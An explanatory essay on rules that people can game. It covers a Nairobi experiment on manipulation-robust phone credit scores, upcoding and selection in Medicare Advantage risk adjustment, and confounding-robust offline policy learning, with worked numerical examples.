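To get these figures, the researchers first estimated each person's natural behaviour from the control weeks. They then estimated how hard it was to change behaviour, choosing the values that best explained how people responded to the random payments, and used the remaining differences between people to estimate how widely γ varies. People at the 90th percentile of γ found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. People who called their technical skills advanced found it only about 9% easier.

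Changing one behaviour can also change another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. The model can account for such links, but the data were too noisy to estimate most of them, so the researchers set them all to zero.

### How the estimator shifts weight

Let y be the payment a person should receive, n their natural behaviour, and π(x) = α + β · x the formula applied to their observed behaviour x. Ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise

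E[(y − α − β · n)²],

which assumes that people will go on behaving naturally. The estimator of Björkegren and colleagues instead minimises

E[(y − α − β · (n + γC⁻¹β))²],

where C is the diagonal matrix of the costs c_k. The added term γC⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the formula itself will cause. Because β appears there too, the method evaluates each possible formula on the behaviour it would produce.

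Gaming raises a person's score by γS, where

S = β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ + …

If everyone had the same γ, all scores would rise equally, and lowering α would cancel the increase. The harm comes from differences in γ, because skilled gamers then receive more than equally deserving people. If γ is unrelated to y and to natural behaviour, and α removes the average increase, the expected loss is

(loss without gaming) + Var(γ) × S².

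The second term penalises weights on cheap behaviours most, since each squared weight in S is divided by its cost.

Suppose, for example, that y = 1.4x₁ + x₂ plus some noise, where x₁ and x₂ are natural behaviours that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The costs are 0.4 for x₁ and 3.2 for x₂. Half the population ignores the rule (γ = 0) and the other half responds (γ = 1). Ordinary regression uses the weights 1.4 and 1, so the responders raise their scores by

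1.4²/0.4 + 1²/3.2 = 5.21.

This adds 13.6 to the mean squared error. Lowering everyone's score by the average increase of 2.61 would reduce the added error to 6.8. The new estimator also changes the weights, to 0.59 and 0.85. With these weights, responders gain only 1.10 and the added error is 0.98, including the increase in error from predicting natural behaviour less accurately.

It is not always best to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to manipulate. If the people who should receive more are also better at gaming the rule, their gaming helps identify them. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case like this, where gaming lowers the squared error of their rule from 33.1 to 10.4.

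### Secret and disclosed rules

The standard method in the experiment was LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. Both methods could use at most three behaviours per formula, so that participants could read it on a small screen. These are the formulas for income, with weights in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | LASSO weight | Robust weight |
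|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust formula reduces the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls made by only 13%. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

The next table shows how far people's payments typically were from what they should have received (root mean squared error in dollars, averaged over all traits).

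| | LASSO | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from control weeks, without gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Secret rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than LASSO's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). When the formula was secret, the difference was 2% and could easily be due to chance.

Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret LASSO rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%, an increase 59% smaller, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. If a lender already used the robust rule in secret, disclosing it would raise the error from 3.71 to 4.13, or 11%.

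Secrecy worked mainly because people guessed wrong. Across all the secret challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the formula rewarded. When people could see the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of these changes were statistically significant on their own. Participants had a week to work on an unfamiliar challenge, and a fraudster with 30 SIM cards and several months could learn much more about a secret rule.

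### Why income alone shows so little

For the income challenge, the errors under disclosure were $3.68 for LASSO and $3.48 for the robust rule, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.495). Participants had little reason to game this formula. In one disclosed version that Björkegren and colleagues quote in the appendix, ten extra calls earned 5 shillings, or 5 cents, although the advertised maximum was $10.

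Phone use also predicted income poorly in this group. Ten measures together explained 2.6% of the variation in income, which reduces the typical error by a little over 1% compared with predicting the average for everyone. The researchers attribute this to having observed a small sample of similar people only briefly. A real lender with more data and more varied customers might predict better, and would then have more to lose from gaming.

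The clearer result comes from pooling eight traits, four of which measure phone use or social contact. One of these four is the number of texts a person sent in their first week. A formula that predicts this from later texts is easy to game, but it is a poor stand-in for a credit score. The researchers also chose traits partly because the two methods produced different formulas for them, which they acknowledge may favour traits more sensitive to manipulation. The 11% gain shows that the method can work on rules people can game, but not that a lender would see the same gain on an arbitrary score.

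### How accurate the costs must be

The cost model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed LASSO rules it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds by avoiding formulas that are easy to game, and may not need precise cost estimates.

Simulations with the estimated model support this. For income, LASSO has a predicted error of $3.88 under disclosure. Restricting it to the half of behaviours that are hardest to change lowers the error to $3.60, almost the same as the robust rule's $3.59. But for intelligence, the restricted rule does slightly worse than ordinary LASSO, because the excluded behaviours contained useful information. Deciding which behaviours to exclude also requires some knowledge of how hard they are to change.

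Asking people is a cheaper way to get that knowledge, but the answers were crude. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers imply that making a call costs only 1.4 times as much as sending a text, while the experiment put the ratio at about 14. Even so, a robust income formula based on these guesses has a predicted error of $3.64 and keeps most of the improvement over LASSO. For intelligence, the guesses made no real difference.

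Many companies simply retrain their models as behaviour changes, without estimating how hard each behaviour is to game. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining on the latest data makes the formula alternate between a high and a low weight on the most easily gamed of three behaviours. After a thousand rounds, its squared error is still above 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule. With retraining on all past data, the formula settles and its error reaches 7.2, but a lender would make bad loans while the model learns.

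The estimated costs are least reliable for behaviours that seem hard to change. The method treats a behaviour as nearly fixed when there is little evidence that people responded, so noisy data can make it look safe to use. In January 2020, the researchers estimated the cost of adding a second to the average evening call at 19. After the experiment, they searched more thoroughly for the best-fitting costs and got 19,761. Both figures imply almost no response to small payments, but one survey respondent immediately thought of ringing a friend and leaving the line open all day. If a lender gave call length a large weight because it seemed safe, borrowers could have a strong reason to try this.

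The costs also depend on place and time. An unlimited texting plan would make texts cheaper to send, and a business that sold fake calls could make phone scores easier to game, as the trade in card accounts did for American credit scores. The participants faced each formula for a week, with at most $10 at stake, and none risked losing access to credit. A lender could repeat the random payments from time to time or adjust its cost estimates when phone prices change, but new ways of gaming the scores might appear in between.

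### What the method assumes about causes

Björkegren and colleagues never identify the hidden confounder, and their method doesn't need a causal graph. It makes one causal assumption, that changing phone behaviour doesn't change the outcome y. The experiment guaranteed this by fixing each person's target payment in advance, so participants who gamed the rule could not improve y.

With real loans, some changes in behaviour, such as saving more, may help people repay. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named wanting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. If savings responded strongly to the rule, the estimator would tend to give them less weight, as it did with texts, and borrowers would have less reason to save.

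## Medicare payments set by recorded diagnoses

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, lets members get their care through private Medicare Advantage plans. The insurers that run these plans report their members' diagnoses, and Medicare uses a formula to calculate the insurers' payments from them. This formula helps distribute more than $600 billion a year among American health insurers, and it has the same weakness as the phone scores in Nairobi.

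### From a diagnosis to a payment

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. A private plan instead gets a fixed amount for each member and must cover that member's care. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report to Congress by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), explains that this amount is a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate depends on the plan's bid and on a benchmark for the county. A risk score of 1 represents average spending in traditional Medicare, so a person with a score of 1.5 should cost 50% more than that average.

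The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) calculates the scores using a regression on traditional Medicare claims. The regression estimates how much spending is associated with age, sex and other demographic facts, and with each condition on a list. If someone has several related diagnoses, such as different stages of kidney disease, only the most severe one counts. Diagnoses from one year determine the payments for the next.

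MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022 who did not qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It states each coefficient in dollars, using average spending in traditional Medicare as the base rate:

| Part of the score | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $1,284 |
| Vascular disease | $3,620 |
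| Total | $11,630 |

Without the vascular diagnosis, the plan would get $8,010, so recording it raises the payment by 45%. The man has the disease whether or not anyone records it. His illness is the hidden confounder because it causes both the diagnosis and the spending, and CMS sees only the diagnosis. If a plan adds the code without changing his treatment, the payment goes up but the cost does not. If the new diagnosis leads to new treatment, part of the extra money pays for that care.

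### Overpayment without a false diagnosis

A plan can gain from this even if every diagnosis it reports is true. In a hypothetical population, 40 of every 100 people have vascular disease. Those 40 cost $10,000 a year each and the other 60 cost $6,000, for an average of $7,600. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease in a random half of the people who have it. The regression then estimates a cost of $10,000 for people with the diagnosis and $7,000 for everyone else, because 20 of the 80 people without the diagnosis also have the disease.

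Now a private plan enrols 100 people exactly like these and records all 40 cases. Medicare pays it

(40 × $10,000 + 60 × $7,000) / 100 = $8,200

per member, which is $600 too much. The payments for the ill members are exactly right. The plan makes its money on the healthy ones, whose $7,000 includes part of the cost of people whose illness went unrecorded in the old claims. A dishonest plan that gave all 100 members the diagnosis would get $10,000 for each of them, while the average cost would still be $7,600.

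MedPAC describes the same effect in the real formula. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. The cost of the conditions they leave out inflates the other coefficients.

Higher scores also help a plan attract members. In an illustration by MedPAC, two plans bid $900 a month to care for the same people in a county with a benchmark of $952. The first plan's coding gives these people an average score of 0.97, and the second's gives 1.03. Multiplying the benchmark by the score raises it to $981 for the second plan and lowers it to $923 for the first. Each plan receives 65% of the difference between its adjusted benchmark and its bid, which it must spend mainly on extra benefits, such as eye care or lower charges. The second plan can spend $52 per member per month, and the first only $15. Even with the top quality rating, which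 earns a higher benchmark, a plan with a score of 0.97 would have only $49.

### How plans find diagnoses, and how much it matters

Plans have two especially productive ways of finding diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks a member, sometimes at home, about all of their conditions. In a chart review, the plan's staff search old medical records for conditions that nobody reported. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in these two ways brought plans about $34 billion in 2023, roughly 8% of all payments to them. MedPAC found no record that a doctor or hospital had treated these conditions in the same year.

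Measuring how much a plan's scores are inflated is harder, because a plan with high scores may simply have sicker members. Geruso and Layton's 2014 draft, *Upcoding or Selection?*, gets around this problem by looking at whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the county's average health stays the same, whether those people are healthy or sick. Its average risk score would also stay the same if private plans and doctors in traditional Medicare coded alike. If instead the average score rises by 0.8% when the share of residents in private plans rises by 10 percentage points, the same people must score about 8% higher in a private plan. This method assumes that the county's residents don't become sicker for some other reason at the same time as more of them join private plans.

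Geruso and Layton (2020) put the excess at 6% to 16% in *Upcoding*, the published version. A UT Austin news release about the research, *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), adds that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors. In a 2025 working paper, which MedPAC summarises, Meyers and colleagues found a similar pattern among patients whose doctors joined corporate practices, many of which share in the plans' revenue. Their risk scores rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five, but the patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

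Much of this is lawful. CMS accepts a diagnosis if it comes from a hospital visit or a face-to-face appointment and the medical record supports it. A plan that finds a real, documented case of kidney disease has followed the rules and may also help the patient. But the plan is still gaming the payment system if the patient's care and health stay the same.

Other diagnoses are wrong. The health department's inspector general checked codes that were likely to contain errors and found that the medical record did not support 70% of them. Of the acute strokes that a doctor recorded but no hospital did, 96% were errors, and the doctor should generally have recorded a past stroke instead. These rates do not apply to diagnoses in general, because the auditors selected suspicious ones. MedPAC says the available data are often not enough to distinguish thorough coding from fraud.

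### Members who cost less than their scores predict

A plan can also profit without changing any of the formula's inputs, by enrolling people who cost less than the formula predicts and leaving the others to traditional Medicare. Of the three ways to exploit a rule, this is the one the loan broker uses.

Before 2004, an insurer could profit by enrolling healthy people. That year, Medicare began adjusting payments for diagnoses, which made sick people worth enrolling too. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) explains why insurers could still profit by choosing whom to enroll. Actual costs vary more among people whose predicted costs are high. Suppose half of the people with a predicted cost of $5,000 actually cost $4,000 and half cost $6,000, while half of those with a predicted cost of $20,000 cost $12,000 and half cost $28,000. If Medicare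 pays the predicted cost, a plan that attracts the cheaper half gains $1,000 per person in the healthy group and $8,000 per person in the sick group.

Brown and colleagues used records on individual Medicare members from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who joined private plans with those who stayed in traditional Medicare, before and after the change. After 2004, plans enrolled people with higher scores than before, but these people cost less than others with the same score. Brown and colleagues write in a working paper that firms reduced selection on what the formula included and increased it "along excluded dimensions". They conclude that overpayments rose after the reform and estimate them at $30 billion in 2006. Another draft, by Brown and colleagues (2011), gives $23 billion for the same year, so the total is rather uncertain, but both drafts find that overpayments rose.

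These people can enroll without insurers picking them. MedPAC mentions that some people use less care for reasons unrelated to their health. They may mind less if a plan restricts their choice of doctor or requires approval for treatments, and they may join for the extra benefits. The plan then receives payments based on the spending of people who go to the doctor more often. Insurers can also encourage this by designing benefits that appeal less to people who cost more than their scores predict.

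### The bill for 2026

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, which is 14% more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It divides the difference as follows:

| Source | Share of traditional cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules, before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favourable selection | 11% | 57 |
| Coding, after CMS's adjustment | 4% | 22 |
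| Total | 14% | 76 |

Most plans spend much of what they receive above their bids on extra benefits, worth a record $222 per member per month in 2026, rather than keeping it as profit. Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums cover the cost, including people in traditional Medicare, who don't get the benefits. MedPAC estimates that this adds about $175 per person per year to premiums.

To estimate selection, MedPAC looks at people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It compares what they cost in the year before they moved with what their scores predicted, then estimates how the difference changes over time. Private plans could not yet have added diagnoses to these scores, so the estimate does not count coding twice. For 2023, it implies that plan members would have cost 9% less than predicted if they had been in traditional Medicare.

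To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the scores of plan members with those of people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference to coding, an assumption that MedPAC (2026) states in a presentation of the method. This assumes that there is no hidden difference in health between the two groups. If plan members are sicker than the people they are compared with, the estimate is too high.

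### The insurers' objections

Insurers dispute both estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-aligned Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%. If that is what remains after CMS's adjustment, it is about half of MedPAC's 4%. If it is the difference before the adjustment, MedPAC's comparable figure is 10%, and CMS would already be reducing scores by too much. In response to the general criticism, MedPAC says that adding more characteristics to its comparison hardly changed the result. It also cites a study of laboratory tests and medical records, which found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common among plan members. Yet another study found that plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did. The laboratory study also found more diabetes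 among plan members, however, so the assumption of equal health isn't exactly right.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, makes a weaker argument in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025). CMS may reduce scores by more than the legal minimum of 5.9%, and AHIP treats CMS's decision not to as a rebuttal of MedPAC. However, CMS has applied the minimum every year since 2014, even as MedPAC's estimates changed greatly, so its choice is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

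Industry groups also say that MedPAC relies too much on people who switched from traditional Medicare, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs*. Many members joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible and never spent a year in traditional Medicare. Two recent studies of these members found even more favourable selection than MedPAC finds among switchers, which suggests that MedPAC's method doesn't overstate it.

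The plans' own bids provide another check. Without corrections for selection and coding, the bids would imply that plans provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. With the corrections, the saving is 18%, which is closer to the 12% to 16% found in three recent studies, though two of those used small, unrepresentative samples. If the coding estimate were zero, MedPAC's total would still be $54 billion, so most of the total depends on selection, where the insurers' case looks weaker.

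### Reducing everyone's score

By law, CMS has to lower all private plans' scores to offset the difference in coding. The current reduction is 5.9%, but MedPAC's estimates imply that it should be 9.3% in 2026. A larger reduction, however, would be unfair to plans that record fewer diagnoses. In the invented population, a cut of 7.3% brings the thorough plan's payment down from $8,200 to the correct $7,600. But a plan that recorded only half of the cases, as doctors in traditional Medicare do, would be paid about $7,040 instead of $7,600 and would lose money on the same members.

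Real plans differ at least as much in how intensively they code. In 2024, plans that enrolled 16% of all members coded less than the reduction was meant to offset, so it lost them money, while eight organisations had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. Lowering everyone's phone score in Nairobi would have had the same drawback. MedPAC has suggested sorting plans into three tiers by coding intensity and reducing scores more in the higher tiers.

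MedPAC also recommends using two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a chronic illness counts even if a doctor does not record it one year. If doctors in the invented population have a 50% chance of recording each case in any year, two years of claims include 30 of the 40 cases. The estimated cost of people without the diagnosis then falls from $7,000 to $6,571, and the overpayment to the thorough plan falls from $600 to $343 per member, without any plan changing its behaviour.

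### Giving less weight to diagnoses that plans can inflate

In the UT Austin release, Geruso proposed giving less weight to the conditions "most susceptible to manipulation". V28, the revised formula that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026, does this. It leaves out some diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and limits the weight of others. Plans had reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes without complications less often. CMS now gives all types of diabetes the same weight, so a plan gains nothing by recording a more serious type.

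MedPAC calculates that in 2024, private plans' scores would have been about 18% above those of comparable people under the old formula, but only about 9% above under V28. The organisations that coded most intensively generally lost most, but three that were all between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old formula were at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under the new one. Plans also bid lower to maintain their extra benefits. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that favours payment reform, says they absorbed over three quarters of the lost revenue.

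The gain could erode if plans learn which diagnoses pay best under V28. MedPAC has V28 scores for only one year, and its projection does not explicitly allow for such learning. After a similar revision in 2014, coding intensity at first grew faster than before.

The other risk is more selection. If CMS dropped vascular disease from the invented formula, it would pay $7,600 for everybody. Plans could no longer earn more by recording the disease, but they would gain $1,600 on each healthy member and lose $2,400 on each ill one. A diagnosis that plans can inflate may still help predict costs, and removing it leaves the formula without that information. MedPAC's data on selection end in 2023, before V28 began, so they cannot show whether selection has increased since then.

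### New rules for 2027

In January 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that have no link to a record of a visit. It confirmed the change in its final announcement for 2027, with an exception for people who switch insurers. AHIP had supported limits on these diagnoses, but it objected to the combined effect of all the proposals on funding (AHIP, 2026).

The change will probably do less than V28 did. In *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, Matthew Fiedler (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, cites an estimate that unlinked chart reviews raised average scores by 1.8% in 2021. He doubts CMS's apparent assumption that insurers will recover only a small part of the lost diagnoses by other means, such as asking a doctor to note the condition at the member's next visit. CMS (2026) expected the underlying trend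 in coding to raise scores by 2.45% in 2027 alone. More broadly, Fiedler argues that the gap between coding in private plans and in traditional Medicare has tended to grow whenever policy has not changed.

CMS had also proposed refitting the formula to newer data, but in April it confirmed that it would not do so for 2027 (CMS, 2026). Chris Klomp, one of its leaders, noted that V28 was only in its third year (Becker's, *‘The days of unlimited increases in rate must end’*). The agency kept the reduction for coding at 5.9%. In November it separately proposed cutting the bonuses for plans with high quality ratings by $100 billion (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). These bonuses raise the benchmark and do not depend on a member's risk score.

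### Audits and lawsuits

Audits can recover money that plans received for unsupported diagnoses, but for years they recovered very little. For 2007, CMS audited 37 contracts and recovered only $13.7 million, because it reclaimed money only for the members whose records it had checked. A 2023 rule let CMS apply the error rate in a sample to a larger part of a contract. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit every contract.

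Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued over the 2023 rule, which dropped an allowance CMS had once announced for looser documentation in the traditional Medicare claims behind the formula. If some of the diagnoses in those claims were also unsupported, the coefficients for those diagnoses already reflect a mixture of real and mistaken cases, and removing only the private plans' mistakes could leave the plans underpaid. In September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had not properly explained why it dropped the allowance. The court did not decide whether the allowance was justified, and CMS appealed.

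On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency expects them to recover an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments. The rule is not final, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The Justice Department has also pursued individual insurers. In January 2026, it announced a $556 million settlement with Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health system. According to KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026), the department alleged that Kaiser had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018 and received about $1 billion in improper payments as a result. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing.

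Audits and lawsuits depend on finding a diagnosis that the patient's record does not support. In the invented population, an auditor would find that the records support all 40 diagnoses of vascular disease, and Medicare would keep paying the plan $600 too much per member. An audit would find even less to question in a plan that profits from selection, because such a plan can profit without adding any diagnoses.

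## Policies learned from the logged decisions of others

CMS uses doctors' records to predict what patients will cost. A hospital could go further by training a program on doctors' past treatment choices and their results, then letting it choose treatments. But doctors often act on things they notice and never write down, so the records can have hidden confounders, and the program can learn to prefer the worse treatment.

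In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. It usually does this by trying actions and seeing what happens, as the bandit algorithms did in the casino. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a log of what other people or systems did. From this log it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention healthcare and robotics as promising fields, because large logs may exist where experiments are hard to run. They also warn that medical logs can omit the reasons for doctors' decisions. For example, doctors withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care. If the records omit that reason, a learned policy may withdraw treatment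 from patients who need it.

### A doctor who favours stronger patients

In an invented example, 120 patients have records that look the same. Sixty are strong and sixty are frail, which their doctor can see when they walk in but doesn't write down. The doctor worries about a drug's side effects, so he or she gives the drug to two thirds of the strong patients but only one third of the frail ones.

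| Patients | Number | Number who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, drug | 40 | 30 |
| Strong, no drug | 20 | 16 |
| Frail, drug | 20 | 9 |
| Frail, no drug | 40 | 20 |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by 5 percentage points in each group, but the log doesn't distinguish the groups. It shows that 39 of 60 patients recovered with the drug (65%) and 36 of 60 without it (60%), so a program trained on it will give the drug to everyone. Then 60% of patients will recover, whereas 65% would have recovered if no one had received the drug. The casino's remedy was to ask people what they were about to do, but it is too late for that here because the doctor has already made these decisions.

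A standard way to evaluate a new policy from a log is to weight each patient by 1/e, where e is the probability that the patient would get the treatment they got. This gives more weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment, since they stand in for similar patients who didn't. In the log, everyone had a probability of 0.5, so all the weights are 2 and the averages stay at 65% and 60%. If the log recorded strength, the strong patients on the drug would have a weight of 1/(2/3) = 1.5 and the frail ones a weight of 1/(1/3) = 3. The estimate would then be right:

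(30 × 1.5 + 9 × 3) / (40 × 1.5 + 20 × 3) = 72/120 = 60%.

### An imagined adversary with limited power

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, propose a defence for a hospital that doesn't know the right weights but is willing to limit how wrong the recorded ones can be. Let ẽ be the probability of treatment according to the log, and e the true probability given the hidden confounder as well. The limit applies to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

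1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Suppose Γ is 2 and the recorded probability is 0.5, so the recorded odds are 1. The true odds are then between 1/2 and 2, so the true probability is between 1/3 and 2/3 and the true weight is between 1.5 and 3. In general, if the recorded weight is w, the true weight can be anywhere from 1 + (w − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(w − 1). The invented doctor is exactly at the limit for Γ = 2.

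The method then imagines an adversary who picks the weights within these limits. Nobody in the hospital wants the policy to fail, and the adversary is only a way to calculate the worst case. To make the drug look as bad as possible, the adversary gives the 39 treated patients who recovered a weight of 1.5 and the 21 who didn't a weight of 3:

(39 × 1.5) / (39 × 1.5 + 21 × 3) = 58.5/121.5 ≈ 48%.

Swapping the weights gives the highest possible recovery rate, and the same calculation works for the untreated patients.

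| | In the log | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 65% | 48% | 79% | 60% |
| No drug | 60% | 43% | 75% | 65% |

As with the lender's records, a larger log would not narrow these ranges.

Kallus and Zhou don't look for the policy that seems best. They look for the one that improves most on a baseline, usually current practice, in the worst case. They call the difference between a policy and the baseline regret, and choose the policy π that achieves

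min over π of [ max over allowed weights of (loss under π − loss under the baseline) ].

If the baseline is to give nobody the drug, giving it to everyone could lower the recovery rate by as much as 75 − 48 = 27 points, so the hospital makes no change. It would accept the drug only if Γ were below about 1.11, which allows true probabilities from 47% to 53%. With stronger evidence, it could accept the drug even at Γ = 2. If 54 of the 60 treated patients had recovered, the worst case for the drug would be 82%, nearly 7 points above the best case without it.

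Real policies treat some patients and not others, depending on what the records show. For any such policy, a computer can find the worst weights by sorting the patients by how much their outcomes count against the policy. It gives the highest weight to everyone above a cutoff and the lowest to the rest, and searches for the most damaging cutoff. It then adjusts the policy slightly to do better against these weights, and repeats.

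Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy's true regret is at most its worst-case regret in the data plus an error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. Because the method can always choose the baseline, whose regret against itself is zero, the chosen policy should be no worse than the baseline, apart from that error. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that every patient had some chance of each treatment, that the policies considered aren't too complex, and that the true weights lie within the limits.

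The method guarantees only that a new policy will do no worse than the baseline, so it can leave a harmful baseline in place. If the invented hospital already gave everyone the drug, the method would keep that policy, because in the worst case stopping would lower the recovery rate by 79 − 43 = 36 points, even though the drug actually lowers it by 5 points.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive formulas for both this criterion and one that chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. The second criterion needs no baseline, but in the example it selects the drug, because 48% is better than 43%. It would do so for any finite Γ, because the drug has the better record and the two treatments have the same recorded probability, so assuming the worst about both doesn't change their order.

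### Choosing the limit

No one can determine the right value of Γ from the log. Kallus and Zhou say that assuming a finite Γ is as untestable as assuming there is no hidden confounding. They conclude that if a hospital knows nothing about what the log leaves out, it must allow an unlimited Γ, and then it has no hope of an improvement that is sure to be safe.

Kallus and Zhou suggest setting Γ, the limit on how much hidden variables can change the odds of treatment, by comparing hidden variables with recorded ones. A hospital can remove age from its data, estimate each patient's probability of treatment again, and see how much the odds change. If they change by a factor of at most 1.5, and the doctors are confident that they left out nothing as important as age, then 1.5 is a reasonable limit. The hospital can also look for an impossible effect. If the drug appears to prevent broken bones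 in the log, but is known not to, Γ must be large enough to explain that result. Kallus and Zhou recommend choosing a value that is too large rather than too small, though the hospital will then keep its current practice more often.

If the hospital in the example set the limit at 1.5, it would be too low for its doctor, whose decisions require a Γ of 2, but the hospital would still be right to reject the drug. Some decisions exceed any finite limit. In the earlier example of a clinic where age alone decided the treatment, the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so the odds are zero or infinite. The clinic cannot learn how older patients would fare on the treatment they never received by reweighting the younger patients' results.

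Other data can make the limit on Γ unnecessary. A hospital might have an imperfect measure of strength, such as grip, or an instrument like the lender's changing rules. Liao and colleagues use such variables and combine data from several sources when no single source contains enough. Their method replaces the limit with other assumptions, including ones about which causal relationships stay the same across sources.

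### Tests with heart disease and stroke

Observational data misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. As Kallus and Zhou recount, early studies suggested that the therapy protected women from coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. The therapy seemed to reduce heart disease by 40–50% in the observational study, but investigators stopped it early in the trial because heart disease had become dangerously common among the women who received it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

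Kallus and Zhou used data from both studies in a partly simulated test, so they could train policies on confounded records and check those policies against the trial. They report that ordinary policy learning caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline for various possible treatment effects.

They ran another test on data from 7,233 patients in the International Stroke Trial who received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Heparin was harmful on average, according to a score that combined deaths, repeated strokes, side effects and recovery. Since the trial had assigned treatments at random, the researchers had to create the confounding themselves. They removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They then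 trained policies on about 2,430 of the remaining patients at a time and tested them on other patients from the trial.

With a Γ close to 1, the robust policies did about as badly as ordinary ones. With larger values they did better than giving nobody heparin, and above about 2.5 they gave it to essentially nobody. Between roughly 1.35 and 1.65, they selected 1–20% of patients as candidates for heparin. These patients tended to have a higher predicted risk of death, a prediction the researchers had kept out of the training data.

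The evidence doesn't fully support Kallus and Zhou's conclusion that their method treats exactly the patients who stand to benefit. The review of earlier trials that they cite reports only that heparin may help the highest-risk patients, for whom data are lacking. The test also violates the assumption behind their guarantee. Patients who would have done worst on heparin never appear among those who took it, so their probability of taking it in the data is zero, which no finite Γ allows. The result suggests that the method can help even when its assumption is false, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

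They also tried a less cautious version that limits the total error in the weights, for cases where hidden factors affect only a few patients. It did well on simulated data but worse than the original on the stroke patients.

### When the value of a policy cannot be recovered

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, show how much harder this makes the problem. An example along the lines of their proof has a doctor who decides each day whether to treat a patient. Untreated patients always have a bad day. For treated patients, the result depends on a hidden factor that changes at random from day to day. There are two possible worlds:

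- In the first, treatment would work on 20% of days. The doctor is a good judge and treats on 80% of those days, but on only 20% of the others.
- In the second, treatment would work on 80% of days. The doctor is a bad judge and treats on 20% of those days, but on 80% of the others.

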